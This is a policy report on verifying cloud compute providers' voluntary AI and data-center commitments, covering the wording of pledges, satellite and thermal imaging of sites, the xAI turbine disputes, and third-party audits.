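# Verifying cloud compute providers' compliance with voluntary AI commitments

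## Cloud providers, their promises and what it means to verify them

Cloud compute providers are companies that rent out computing power in data centers they own or operate. Most organizations that train or run large artificial intelligence (AI) models rent at least some of the chips they use, by the hour or under contracts lasting years, from providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and CoreWeave.

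Some cloud providers have made public promises about the sites they build, how they manage AI risks in their own business, and what customers may do with rented chips. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law requires them, though a promise may become enforceable if a buyer gets it written into a contract. Verifying a commitment means using evidence, not just the provider's word, to find out whether the provider does what it promised.

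### Who sells computing power to whom

Supplying computing power for AI involves several companies. A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs the chips, and a manufacturer, most often TSMC in Taiwan, makes them. Other firms assemble the chips into servers. A data center owner supplies the building, the power connection and the cooling. The cloud provider installs the servers, links them into a network and rents them out. Sometimes a reseller rents capacity in bulk and sells it on in smaller portions. The AI developer uses the chips for training (fitting a model to data) or inference (running a finished model to answer requests). A person or firm then uses the finished product.

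Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), and they rent out storage, databases and ordinary computing along with AI chips. Neoclouds are newer providers, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that mainly rent out AI chips. A neocloud often leases its building from a separate owner, so the company that knows about the chips may not be the one that knows about the power connection.

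One company can also hold several places in the chain. Google designs its own AI chips, owns data centers, rents out computing power and develops the Gemini models. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips, build models and rent computing power to other AI developers. Such a company may sign a commitment as a developer of AI models, in which case the commitment doesn't cover its business of renting out chips.

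In this report, the buyer is the organisation that rents computing power and wants to know whether its provider keeps its promises. The buyer usually doesn't know who the provider's other customers are, though they often rent computing power in the same building. Providers keep customers' identities and workloads confidential, which benefits the buyer too. Resale makes customers even harder to identify, because the provider may know the reseller but not the organisation using the computing power.

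### Promises about sites

The most concrete promises of 2026 concern buildings, electricity and water. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, announced Amazon's Data Center Commitment on 2 October in *The race our nation can’t afford to lose* (Garman, 2026). Amazon promised to keep its facilities from driving up local electricity bills and to publish annual figures on energy and water use, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon vows US$1 billion for data centre towns, decries ‘myths’*. It also pledged more than $1 billion over five years for the communities that host its sites.

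Tom's Hardware's *Amazon ends secret data center pacts and pledges $1 billion* also reports that Amazon will hold open houses for residents and disclose projects as early as possible. Its annual figures will cover efficiency and the share of carbon-free electricity as well as total consumption, and backup generators at new sites will meet the US Environmental Protection Agency's Tier 4 emissions standards. Amazon has also given up nondisclosure agreements with government agencies, and The Indian Express' *Amazon promises more local funding and less secrecy around data centers* reports that this extends to public utilities. The promise is weaker for projects that another company starts and Amazon later joins, where Amazon will only try to prevent that company's agreement from limiting what Amazon or a government body can say.

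Other companies made similar promises earlier in the year. In January, Microsoft pledged to pay its data centers' full power costs and to stop requesting local tax breaks, and it too has since renounced nondisclosure agreements with local governments. In March, Meta, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and the three hyperscalers signed a White House pledge on electricity, The Straits Times reports. They promised to supply the electricity for their new data centers themselves and to pay for the grid upgrades those sites need.

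These promises all respond to local opposition to data center construction. More than 100 local moratoriums on data centers were under consideration in the United States when Amazon published its commitment, and The Indian Express observed that the promises dealt almost entirely with neighbouring communities and did not address the debate over AI safety. A buyer worried about dangerous uses of AI learns little from them. They are still useful for studying verification because they concern physical things that an outsider can sometimes see or measure.

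### Promises about the provider's own conduct

Voluntary promises about AI safety began in earnest in July 2023, when the Biden administration secured commitments from seven companies. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, listed them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The commitments included having people inside and outside the companies test models before release, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. Some commitments called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted that the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Researchers have since scored the signatories on their compliance. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) added more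 signatories that September, including Nvidia and IBM, which also runs a cloud business.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the sixteen original signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set its own threshold for intolerable risk in that framework. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that threshold.

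On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces much of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, should have four layers of controls and audits:

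- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and for unauthorised access to computer systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The Tribune says in its own words that the document "mandates" these layers. Infosecurity Magazine uses "should", which is closer to the original wording, and adds that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

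The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* both report that Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella attended the lunch at which the executives agreed the text. Google is therefore the only one of the three hyperscalers in the Accord. A buyer who rents from Amazon or Microsoft cannot appeal to the Accord, though their absence does not prove that either company has weaker controls. A buyer who rents from Google can appeal to it only for Google's own models, because the four layers apply to companies as trainers and deployers of models.

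Some dates came later, when officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026. According to the White House statement quoted in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is softer, since each company "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding, but the quoted wording does not support that. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what consequences, if any, would follow a missed date.

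The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on relations between Britain and the United States, published the newest text, the ten Dumfries House Principles, on 4 December 2026 after talks convened by King Charles III. Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and humans should make any decision to kill, convict or deny someone care or liberty. Accounts of who is committed to the principles conflict. Citing the BBC, LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the "signatories". Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that companies including Amazon helped to draft the text but that none has formally signed it. Freedom Bunker is a little-known site and the only source for that claim, so the question remains open. The answer may matter little in practice, because the principles' stated aim, according to IT-Online's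 *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and Freedom Bunker finds neither enforcement nor a reporting requirement in them.

| Commitment | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | signed | signed | signed |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | signed | signed | signed |
| White House power pledge, March 2026 | signed | signed | signed |
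| White House Accord, September 2026 | attended, did not sign | attended, did not sign | signed |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | took part; signature unclear | listed by the BBC; formal signature disputed | listed by the BBC; formal signature disputed |

CoreWeave and Nebius are on none of the first four lists, so a buyer who rents from either neocloud has no commitments from its provider under the best-known voluntary texts on AI.

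### Promises about customers

Cloud providers publish acceptable use policies, but the obligations in them fall on customers. The Amazon Web Services policy, for example, forbids customers to use the service for illegal or fraudulent activity, to encourage violence or to break into other computer systems. Other large providers have similar policies. Amazon states that it *may* investigate suspected violations, which does not oblige it to look for them. A provider could therefore comply fully with its own policy even if it discovered none of its customers' violations.

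A promise to make know-your-customer (KYC) checks would go further. KYC means verifying who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. The law requires banks to do this. In 2023 Microsoft argued for a comparable legal duty in AI, which it called KY3C (know your cloud, your customers and your content), but supporting a law does not commit a company to making the checks without one.

None of the texts in the table fills this gap. The 2023 and 2024 commitments concern the signatories' own models, and the power pledge concerns electricity. The Accord mentions customers as people to reassure. Its four layers are meant to give each company, "its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology, as quoted by The Tribune. The closest statement in the Dumfries House Principles, going by Freedom Bunker's summary, is that those who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards should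 be held to account. That might cover a reckless customer, but it specifies no action for the company renting out the chips.

The promises are weakest where a buyer is least able to observe what the provider does. Nobody outside the provider can see that a shell company has rented two thousand chips, whereas a neighbour can see a row of diesel generators.

### What makes a promise checkable

The wording of a promise determines much of what evidence could show about whether it was kept. A checkable promise has a named actor, an observable fact, a date and a threshold. Without a named actor, nobody is responsible for a failure, and without an observable fact, there is nothing to inspect. A promise with no date can always be kept later. The threshold marks the line between keeping the promise and breaking it, and drafters leave it out more often than the other three.

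| Promise | Actor | Observable fact | Date | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish energy and water figures | Amazon | the publication | every year | none for how finely to break the figures down |
| Do not drive up local electricity bills | Amazon | bills, compared with what they would have been | none | no increase |
| Use Tier 4 backup generators | Amazon | the generators' emissions rating | at new sites | varies with engine power and generator class |
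| Hire an external auditor | each Accord signatory | the appointment | 31 December 2026 | none for the scope of the audit |
| Implement robust internal controls | each Accord signatory | mostly invisible from outside | minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | "robust", undefined |

Amazon's promise about electricity bills is hard to check, even though it has a named actor and a clear threshold, because bills rise for many reasons. To show that a data center caused an increase, an investigator has to estimate what residents would have paid without it, and two competent economists could easily disagree on that estimate. The Indian Express reports that Garman attributes rising costs to utility infrastructure that was overdue for an upgrade.

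The generator promise is unverifiable for a different reason. According to Tom's Hardware, Tier 4 limits depend on the engine's power and class, and Amazon has not specified which classes it will install. An inspector would need that information to know which limit applied.

Published figures can lack the detail needed to check them. Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers* notes that Google and Meta report water withdrawals for every municipality in which they operate, whereas Amazon gave only a total. A resident of one town can compare Google's figure with the local water utility's records, but a company-wide total can't be checked this way and can obscure very high water use at a single site. Amazon also claims that its average facility uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, but Tom's Hardware objects that this average combines ordinary cloud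 sites with new AI sites, whose cooling needs are quite different.

The Accord's main weakness is its wording. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) judges the text by CFIUS's own standard. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can make companies accept conditions, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's central sentence begins "we believe each company should implement", and the former official writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" because they are unfalsifiable. A company can say it believes it should hire an auditor and then not hire one without contradicting itself.

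Taken one at a time, the four criteria give a slightly more mixed result. The Accord does poorly on effectiveness because, according to the essay, nothing in it changes the commercial incentive to keep pushing frontier capabilities. It does better on verifiability because one of its four layers is an external auditor, who could find a great deal if given real access. It provides for monitoring, but the reports go to the company's own board, so outside buyers don't see them. It has no enforcement. Stan notes that the text contains no penalties, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement of the commitments, which the president called "morally binding".

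Near the end, the signatories write more firmly that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This sentence says who will act and commits them to it, which the wording with "should" does not, but it still refers back to controls that the document calls robust without defining the word. The December deadlines do more to fix the text's vagueness, because from 1 January 2027 a buyer can check whether each signatory has an external auditor by asking for the auditor's name.

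Loose wording has defenders. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but lists questions it leaves open. The general argument for such texts is that nobody yet knows which controls work best on frontier models, so a precise rule written today may lock in the wrong test. Vague terms also attract more signatures. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who drafted the text according to the reports that Stan collects, called it a start and something "the whole industry could come to". A voluntary promise may also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices.

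The argument from flexibility has some support, since the loose text had acquired dates nine weeks after the signing. The argument from breadth is weaker, because two of the three hyperscalers stayed out of even this undemanding document. A Federal Trade Commission deception case requires a statement that someone can show to be false, and vague wording makes that harder, so a more flexible text will usually have less legal force. A buyer can sensibly treat a loose promise as the start of a negotiation, but the promise is hard to check until someone adds the missing parts in a follow-up text or a contract.

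### How good is a check?

Even a well-worded promise needs an effective check, and two numbers measure how effective a check is. The detection probability is the chance that the check reveals an existing breach. The false alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that the check flags as breaches. Neither number means much alone, because a check that flags every case has a detection probability of 100% but can't distinguish breaches from compliance.

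A hypothetical provider, used here to simplify the arithmetic, owns one site with 200 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electrical power available to its computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. Besides the buyer, it has 400 large customers, four of whom (1%) break its rules on what customers may do. The buyer knows that the provider has published these rules, but doesn't know who the 400 customers are or which four break the rules.

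If the four rule-breakers are of average size, each uses half a megawatt, and together they use 2 MW of the invented site's 200 MW of IT power. A data center's power usage effectiveness is its total power divided by its IT power. Tom's Hardware gives Amazon's worldwide figure for 2025 as 1.14 and an industry average of 1.25. The site would draw 228 MW in total at the first value and 250 MW at the second. Uncertainty about cooling efficiency alone can therefore hide the four from an outsider, since the 22 MW difference is eleven times the computing power they use.

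Now suppose that someone can check each customer individually, with a detection probability of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%. On average, the check catches three of the four rule-breakers but also flags about 20 of the 396 compliant customers (396 × 0.05 = 19.8). Only 13% of the roughly 23 flagged customers have broken the rules. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.5%, only about two compliant customers are flagged, and the share of flagged customers who have broken the rules rises to 60%. When breaches are rare, reducing false alarms can improve a check more than catching the last rule-breaker would.

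A buyer who learns only the total number of flags is in a worse position. At the 5% rate, a provider with 400 customers and no rule-breakers would produce about 20 flags, and the invented provider produces about 23. The standard deviation of such a count is 4.4, so the buyer can learn almost nothing from the total about which kind of provider it has. Someone has to follow up the individual flags, which requires the customers' identities, and the buyer does not have them.

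Whether the invented provider has broken a promise depends on what it promised. If it guaranteed that no customer would ever break its rules, four violations are four breaches. If it promised to verify every customer's identity before renting out chips and to suspend any violator within 30 days of learning of a violation, it may have kept its word, because the four could have passed honest checks and then hidden what they were doing. Verifying the first promise requires evidence about what all 400 customers did, while the evidence for the second is in the provider's own records, which an auditor can inspect without telling the buyer any customer's name. The drawback of the second promise is that a provider can follow its procedure perfectly and still rent chips to all four violators.

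## Satellite images, thermal images and permits

Outsiders can gather some evidence about a provider's sites without the provider's cooperation. Commercial companies sell satellite images, and local governments in the United States publish many of the permits that a data center needs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines these sources in a public database of AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use images of a data center's roof to estimate the chips inside.

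### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI's researchers usually get their leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases before they turn to the images. For example, they learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. They then searched Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings there, which resembled an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A search for one site can also turn up others, as when the researchers came across Amazon Web Services and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

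From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Three features together give it away:

- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, standing around the building or on its roof;
- backup generators, usually diesel, which appear as a row of plain rectangular boxes beside the building;
- a substation, which in the United States is typically a grey slab carrying electrical equipment and cables. In China and the Gulf it often sits inside a building of its own.

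Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, at ten metres per pixel, are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, researchers have to buy images at 30 centimetres per pixel or finer.

Permits fill some of the gaps. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, which lists how many it will have and how powerful each one is. An application may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner. Companies often size their backup power to match a site's peak demand, so the generators are a second clue to the site's size. This clue is becoming less reliable, because some of the largest AI sites now have far less backup power than they need to run at full load.

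### From fans to megawatts

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the amount of heat a site can remove indicates how much computing equipment it can run. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The model takes the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it occupies, and predicts how much heat it can remove. Two formulas then give the site's power:

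IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1 because lights and power supplies also give off heat that the cooling equipment must remove. Peak power usage effectiveness is the value at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes it is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

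The standard example is Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, where one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Given these figures, the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document for the site lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, one cooling tower ton corresponds to three gallons per minute and removes 4,396 watts of heat. The listed capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's prediction.

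That result confirms the cooling estimate but not the step to IT power. If the overhead is between 1 and 1.2, the formula gives the building 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database's entry for the site, lists 79 MW for each of the three finished buildings, or 237 MW in total. The entry does not explain the gap, but one possible reason is that Google installed spare towers. An estimate of the building's IT power based on the fans alone would be more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

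### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips follows from another division:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads account for everything else that draws power in the computer halls, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. For servers not built around Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. At that factor, the hypothetical provider with 200 MW of IT power would have about 115,000 chips if each drew one kilowatt.

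Epoch AI then multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. The result for Omaha is about 199,000 H100-equivalents.

Images don't show which chips are inside a data center, so Epoch AI infers the type from estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, allowing three months between sale and installation. It counts the first Omaha building, which it considers operational since April 2024, as 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the third, operational since about June 2026, as 111,000. Both have 79 MW of IT power, so the difference comes from the assumption that Google filled the later building with newer chips.

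### How far to trust the estimates

According to Epoch AI's own analysis, 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with a true IT power of 200 MW, the estimate would be between 143 and 280 MW. Its model for predicting cooling capacity was almost exactly right in the two cases where the researchers obtained a true figure. Where they had some other reference value, the predictions were 77% to 118% of that value. However, they had adjusted the model using this reference data, so it would probably be somewhat less accurate on new sites. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be as much as twice or half the predicted figure, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

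Suppose the invented provider had promised to keep its site at or below 200 MW of IT power, and a buyer raises the alarm only if the estimate exceeds 280 MW, which is 1.4 times the limit. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, the false alarm rate for a site at exactly 200 MW is 10%. The chance of detecting a breach depends on its size. The figures below assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

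| True IT power | Excess over the promise | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 220 MW | 10% | 18% |
| 300 MW | 50% | 60% |
| 400 MW | 100% | 91% |

An outsider would therefore probably notice if a site was twice its promised size but would usually miss an excess of 10%. More images of the same towers wouldn't help much, because the model would repeat its error each time. Other kinds of evidence help more. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, Epoch AI had six sources, including company reports, the cooling model and the chip model. Their figures for total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

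Some errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The researchers caught the mistake because the result was absurd, and they might have missed a smaller error.

The cooling model also can't handle standard Amazon Web Services buildings, because they have no obvious fans on the outside. One such building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Until then, outsiders must rely more on permits and Amazon's own statements for these buildings.

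Epoch AI's database of data centers has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the global total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are the easiest to miss, and together they could hold a significant amount of computing power. A site's absence from the database is therefore not evidence that it doesn't exist.

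### Comparing announcements with images

Images can also show whether a company has built what it announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests this on two sites. Its author is a trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent assessment of the database.

The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, a large builder of data centers in the region, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW facility with 20 data halls. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the site's perimeter and disturbed soil, so that claim was accurate. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and large stretches of foundation were still bare in May and June. The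 steel frame was only nearing completion in late August.

Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges. The opening date is less ambiguous. In October 2024 the company said that the facility would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but the image from 22 August 2025 shows an unfinished building. By then, Khazna had itself moved the completion of an initial phase to December 2026. The images are evidence that the company's schedule was optimistic, not that it lied.

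The second site is Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its Grok models. The study used it to test how well an analyst can identify equipment. The local utility had published the positions of two substations and the planned capacity of the larger one, 150 MW. The images showed a third substation about as large as that one, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW. The utility later said that xAI had requested 150 MW more and that a new substation would supply it, which is consistent with the inference. Epoch AI's estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The published capacity of 300 MW is within that range, but the range is wide enough to fit many other figures.

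### The gas turbines in Memphis

Colossus also led to the best-documented case of outsiders using images to challenge a data center operator. xAI announced the project in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines to power the site until it was connected to the grid. Neighbours noticed the turbines first. In August the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit group of environmental lawyers, asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits and learned that there were none, according to the center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The department held that temporary turbines didn't need a permit, the Daily Memphian reported in *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024).

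The Federation of American Scientists instead says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and then exceeded that number, but the county's statements at the time contradict this. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025 and received it that July, so the dispute was mainly about whether the turbines needed a permit.

Aerial photographs taken for the environmental lawyers on 31 March 2025 showed 35 turbines at the site. Their combined capacity was 422 MW, about the same as a gas power plant in nearby Brownsville, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, responded that only 15 of the 35 were running. An idle turbine looks much like a running one in an ordinary photograph, so the lawyers arranged a second flight on 24 April with a thermal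 camera and found that more than 30 turbines were giving off heat.

xAI and its supporters defended the turbines as temporary. In May the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* announced that the turbines were leaving because the first substation now supplied 150 MW, though about half would keep running until a second substation opened in the autumn. The Memphis Flyer carried xAI's response to criticism of the permit: the health department had found that the project did not help to push air pollution above national limits. The department itself replied that the temporary turbines had no bearing on the application for 15 permanent ones.

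The department granted a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. A satellite image from the previous day showed at least 24 turbines still on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). xAI later removed the surplus, and an image from 19 October showed 12 turbines.

Nobody settled whether the original 35 turbines had been legal. The county had treated the temporary ones as "nonroad engines", a category meant for equipment such as construction machinery and lawn mowers. The NAACP (2025), the civil rights organisation, appealed, arguing that turbines of this size can't qualify. In December 2025 the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot. The following month the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in a revised rule that even portable or temporary turbines need permits.

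### The same dispute in Mississippi

By then xAI had a second data center, Colossus 2, and had parked 27 turbines on trailers in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. In late January 2026 the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone over them and found 15 running. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* also cites public records showing that xAI had used 18 of the 27 since November. A thermal image records a single moment, and this one missed three of the turbines xAI had used. Such an image can disprove a claim that turbines are idle, but it can't show that they are idle at other times.

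xAI did not answer Floodlight's questions. Mississippi's environmental regulator replied that turbines on trailers were portable and therefore exempt under state law, whatever the EPA's new rule said. In March it approved a permit for 41 turbines at the site. The NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act on 14 April. Around the same time a statement on the website of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* cited the thermal images from Memphis and noted that the EPA had taken no action. The number of turbines kept growing. In August, by which time there were 69 mobile turbines, xAI and its owner SpaceX agreed with the regulator to remove them over 11 months, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceXAI pats itself on the back for removing temporary turbines in Memphis*. The company plans to replace its unpermitted turbines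 with a larger power plant that has a permit, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) adds.

The lawsuit continues. On 19 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request to end it, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports. On 30 October she also refused xAI's request. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that she rejected all three of xAI's arguments: that the turbines were mobile and so exempt, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that lawsuits of this kind by private parties are unconstitutional. At that point she had not decided whether xAI broke the law or ruled on the NAACP's request for an order shutting the turbines down.

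The images settled the factual questions in Memphis within weeks of the first flight, but the legal question was still unresolved after the turbines were gone. A visible breach can also go uncounted for months. Residents had reported turbines by August 2024, but nobody published a full count until April 2025 because nobody had commissioned a flight. Satellite images would have worked just as well for counting them.

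### What images leave out

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, they reasoned that images reveal little about the number, type or power consumption of a site's chips. The study responds that nobody claims satellites can see chips, and that images still provide independent evidence of construction, visible equipment and rough capacity.

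The reply is fair, but it leaves most of the objection in place. Epoch AI's later work reduces the doubt about the number of chips, since the cooling model gives a usable range for a site's IT power. Chip type remains in doubt because Epoch AI takes it from ownership data. Power consumption also remains in doubt, because an analyst can count fans but can't see how fast they turn, so the model estimates how much power a site could use, not how much it does use. Photographs taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of racks will stand, which helps a little with quantity, but they can't show what the company later puts in the racks.

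Thermal cameras could provide some of the missing information about power consumption. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, because AI chips produce heat that is hard to mask. Their evidence is a review of waste heat in data centers, not a trial on a hidden site. They also say that operators could evade detection by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

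The thermal images from Memphis and Southaven don't settle the question either, because they were taken from a plane and a drone and show gas turbines, which are far hotter than a data center's roof. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite that went into orbit in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, so one of the large fans in Omaha would span less than two of its pixels. The Federation of American Scientists thinks useful signs of heat from buildings and equipment would probably be visible at that resolution, but leaves testing this to future research.

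In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are less confident that any method will find hidden sites. They prefer to track chips through the supply chain, because covert data centers may be hard to detect and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Like Wasil and colleagues, they are considering a government that hides a data center from a rival, whereas a cloud provider has customers to attract and usually wants people to know about its buildings. For a buyer, infrared would be more useful at a known site, to check whether a building that the provider calls operational is running. At Omaha, Epoch AI judged this partly from how many months had passed since the builders finished the roof.

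### Which promises images can test

Images are most useful for checking promises about construction. For example, Amazon has promised to disclose projects as early as possible, and an outsider can compare the date of an announcement with the date when work first became visible on the site. At Ajman, fenced construction yards were visible on 3 May 2024, more than five months before Khazna announced the project. Amazon set no deadline, so a similar gap at one of its sites wouldn't prove a breach, but residents could cite it when arguing about whether the company disclosed the project early enough.

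Outsiders can check promises about size only roughly, and without a second kind of evidence they can catch only a large excess. On-site power generation is easier to check because turbines and generators stand outdoors and can be counted from overhead. To check Amazon's promise to install Tier 4 generators, an inspector also needs each engine's emissions rating, which would have to come from a permit or the manufacturer. An image can show a new substation but not who paid for it, which is what the White House power pledge is about. Cooling towers suggest that a site evaporates water, but only meter readings show how much.

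Images reveal almost nothing about customers. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI labels its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". When AI companies rent from a hyperscaler, the arrangement is often secret. A neocloud may share a building with other tenants, and the fans on the roof serve all of them. The four rule-breakers at the invented site use 2 MW, while an estimate of that site's 200 MW could easily be wrong by 50 MW. A chip also gives off much the same heat whether a customer is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. An estimate of total capacity may still be useful to compare with what a provider declares.

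## Third-party audits and certificates

A third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body that is neither the provider nor the buyer. The auditor can examine things that satellite images don't show, such as the provider's customer files and the work of the staff who keep them. An audit requires the provider's cooperation, and the provider usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and proposes which parts of the business to examine.

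### How an audit proceeds

Suppose an auditor has to check the invented provider's promise to verify customers' identities and suspend violators within 30 days. The auditor and the provider first agree on which promises, sites and months the audit covers. The auditor then collects the written procedure for accepting customers and interviews the staff who apply it, because their daily practice may differ from the document. Next, the auditor checks that each file in a sample of customer files contains proof of identity dated before the first rental. To test the suspension rule, the auditor can compare the date the provider learned of each recorded violation with the date it suspended the account. The audit ends with an opinion, which can be favourable overall and still list exceptions.

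The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) contain detailed instructions for auditors. The Alliance is an industry association that publishes security frameworks for cloud computing. To audit how a provider develops software, for example, an auditor reads the written process, interviews staff, reviews the ticketing system and inspects samples such as vulnerability scans and evidence of the resulting patches. If an earlier audit found problems, the auditor checks whether the provider carried out a sample of the planned corrections. Other instructions are less demanding. For the application security policy, an auditor could work mostly from paperwork, reading the policy, judging whether it is adequate and effective, and looking for evidence of a yearly review.

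### What the resulting documents show

A provider that calls itself "audited" or "certified" may be relying on any of several documents. The table shows how four of them apply to the promise about identity checks.

| Document | Who stands behind it | What a buyer could learn about identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own statement | the provider | the provider claims to check every customer |
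| Certificate | a certification body | the provider runs a management system that meets a standard, within a named scope |
| Report on the design of controls | an independent accounting firm | on 30 June, the procedure was suitable and in place |
| Report on whether controls worked over a period | an independent accounting firm | from January to June, staff followed the procedure in the files tested, apart from the listed exceptions |

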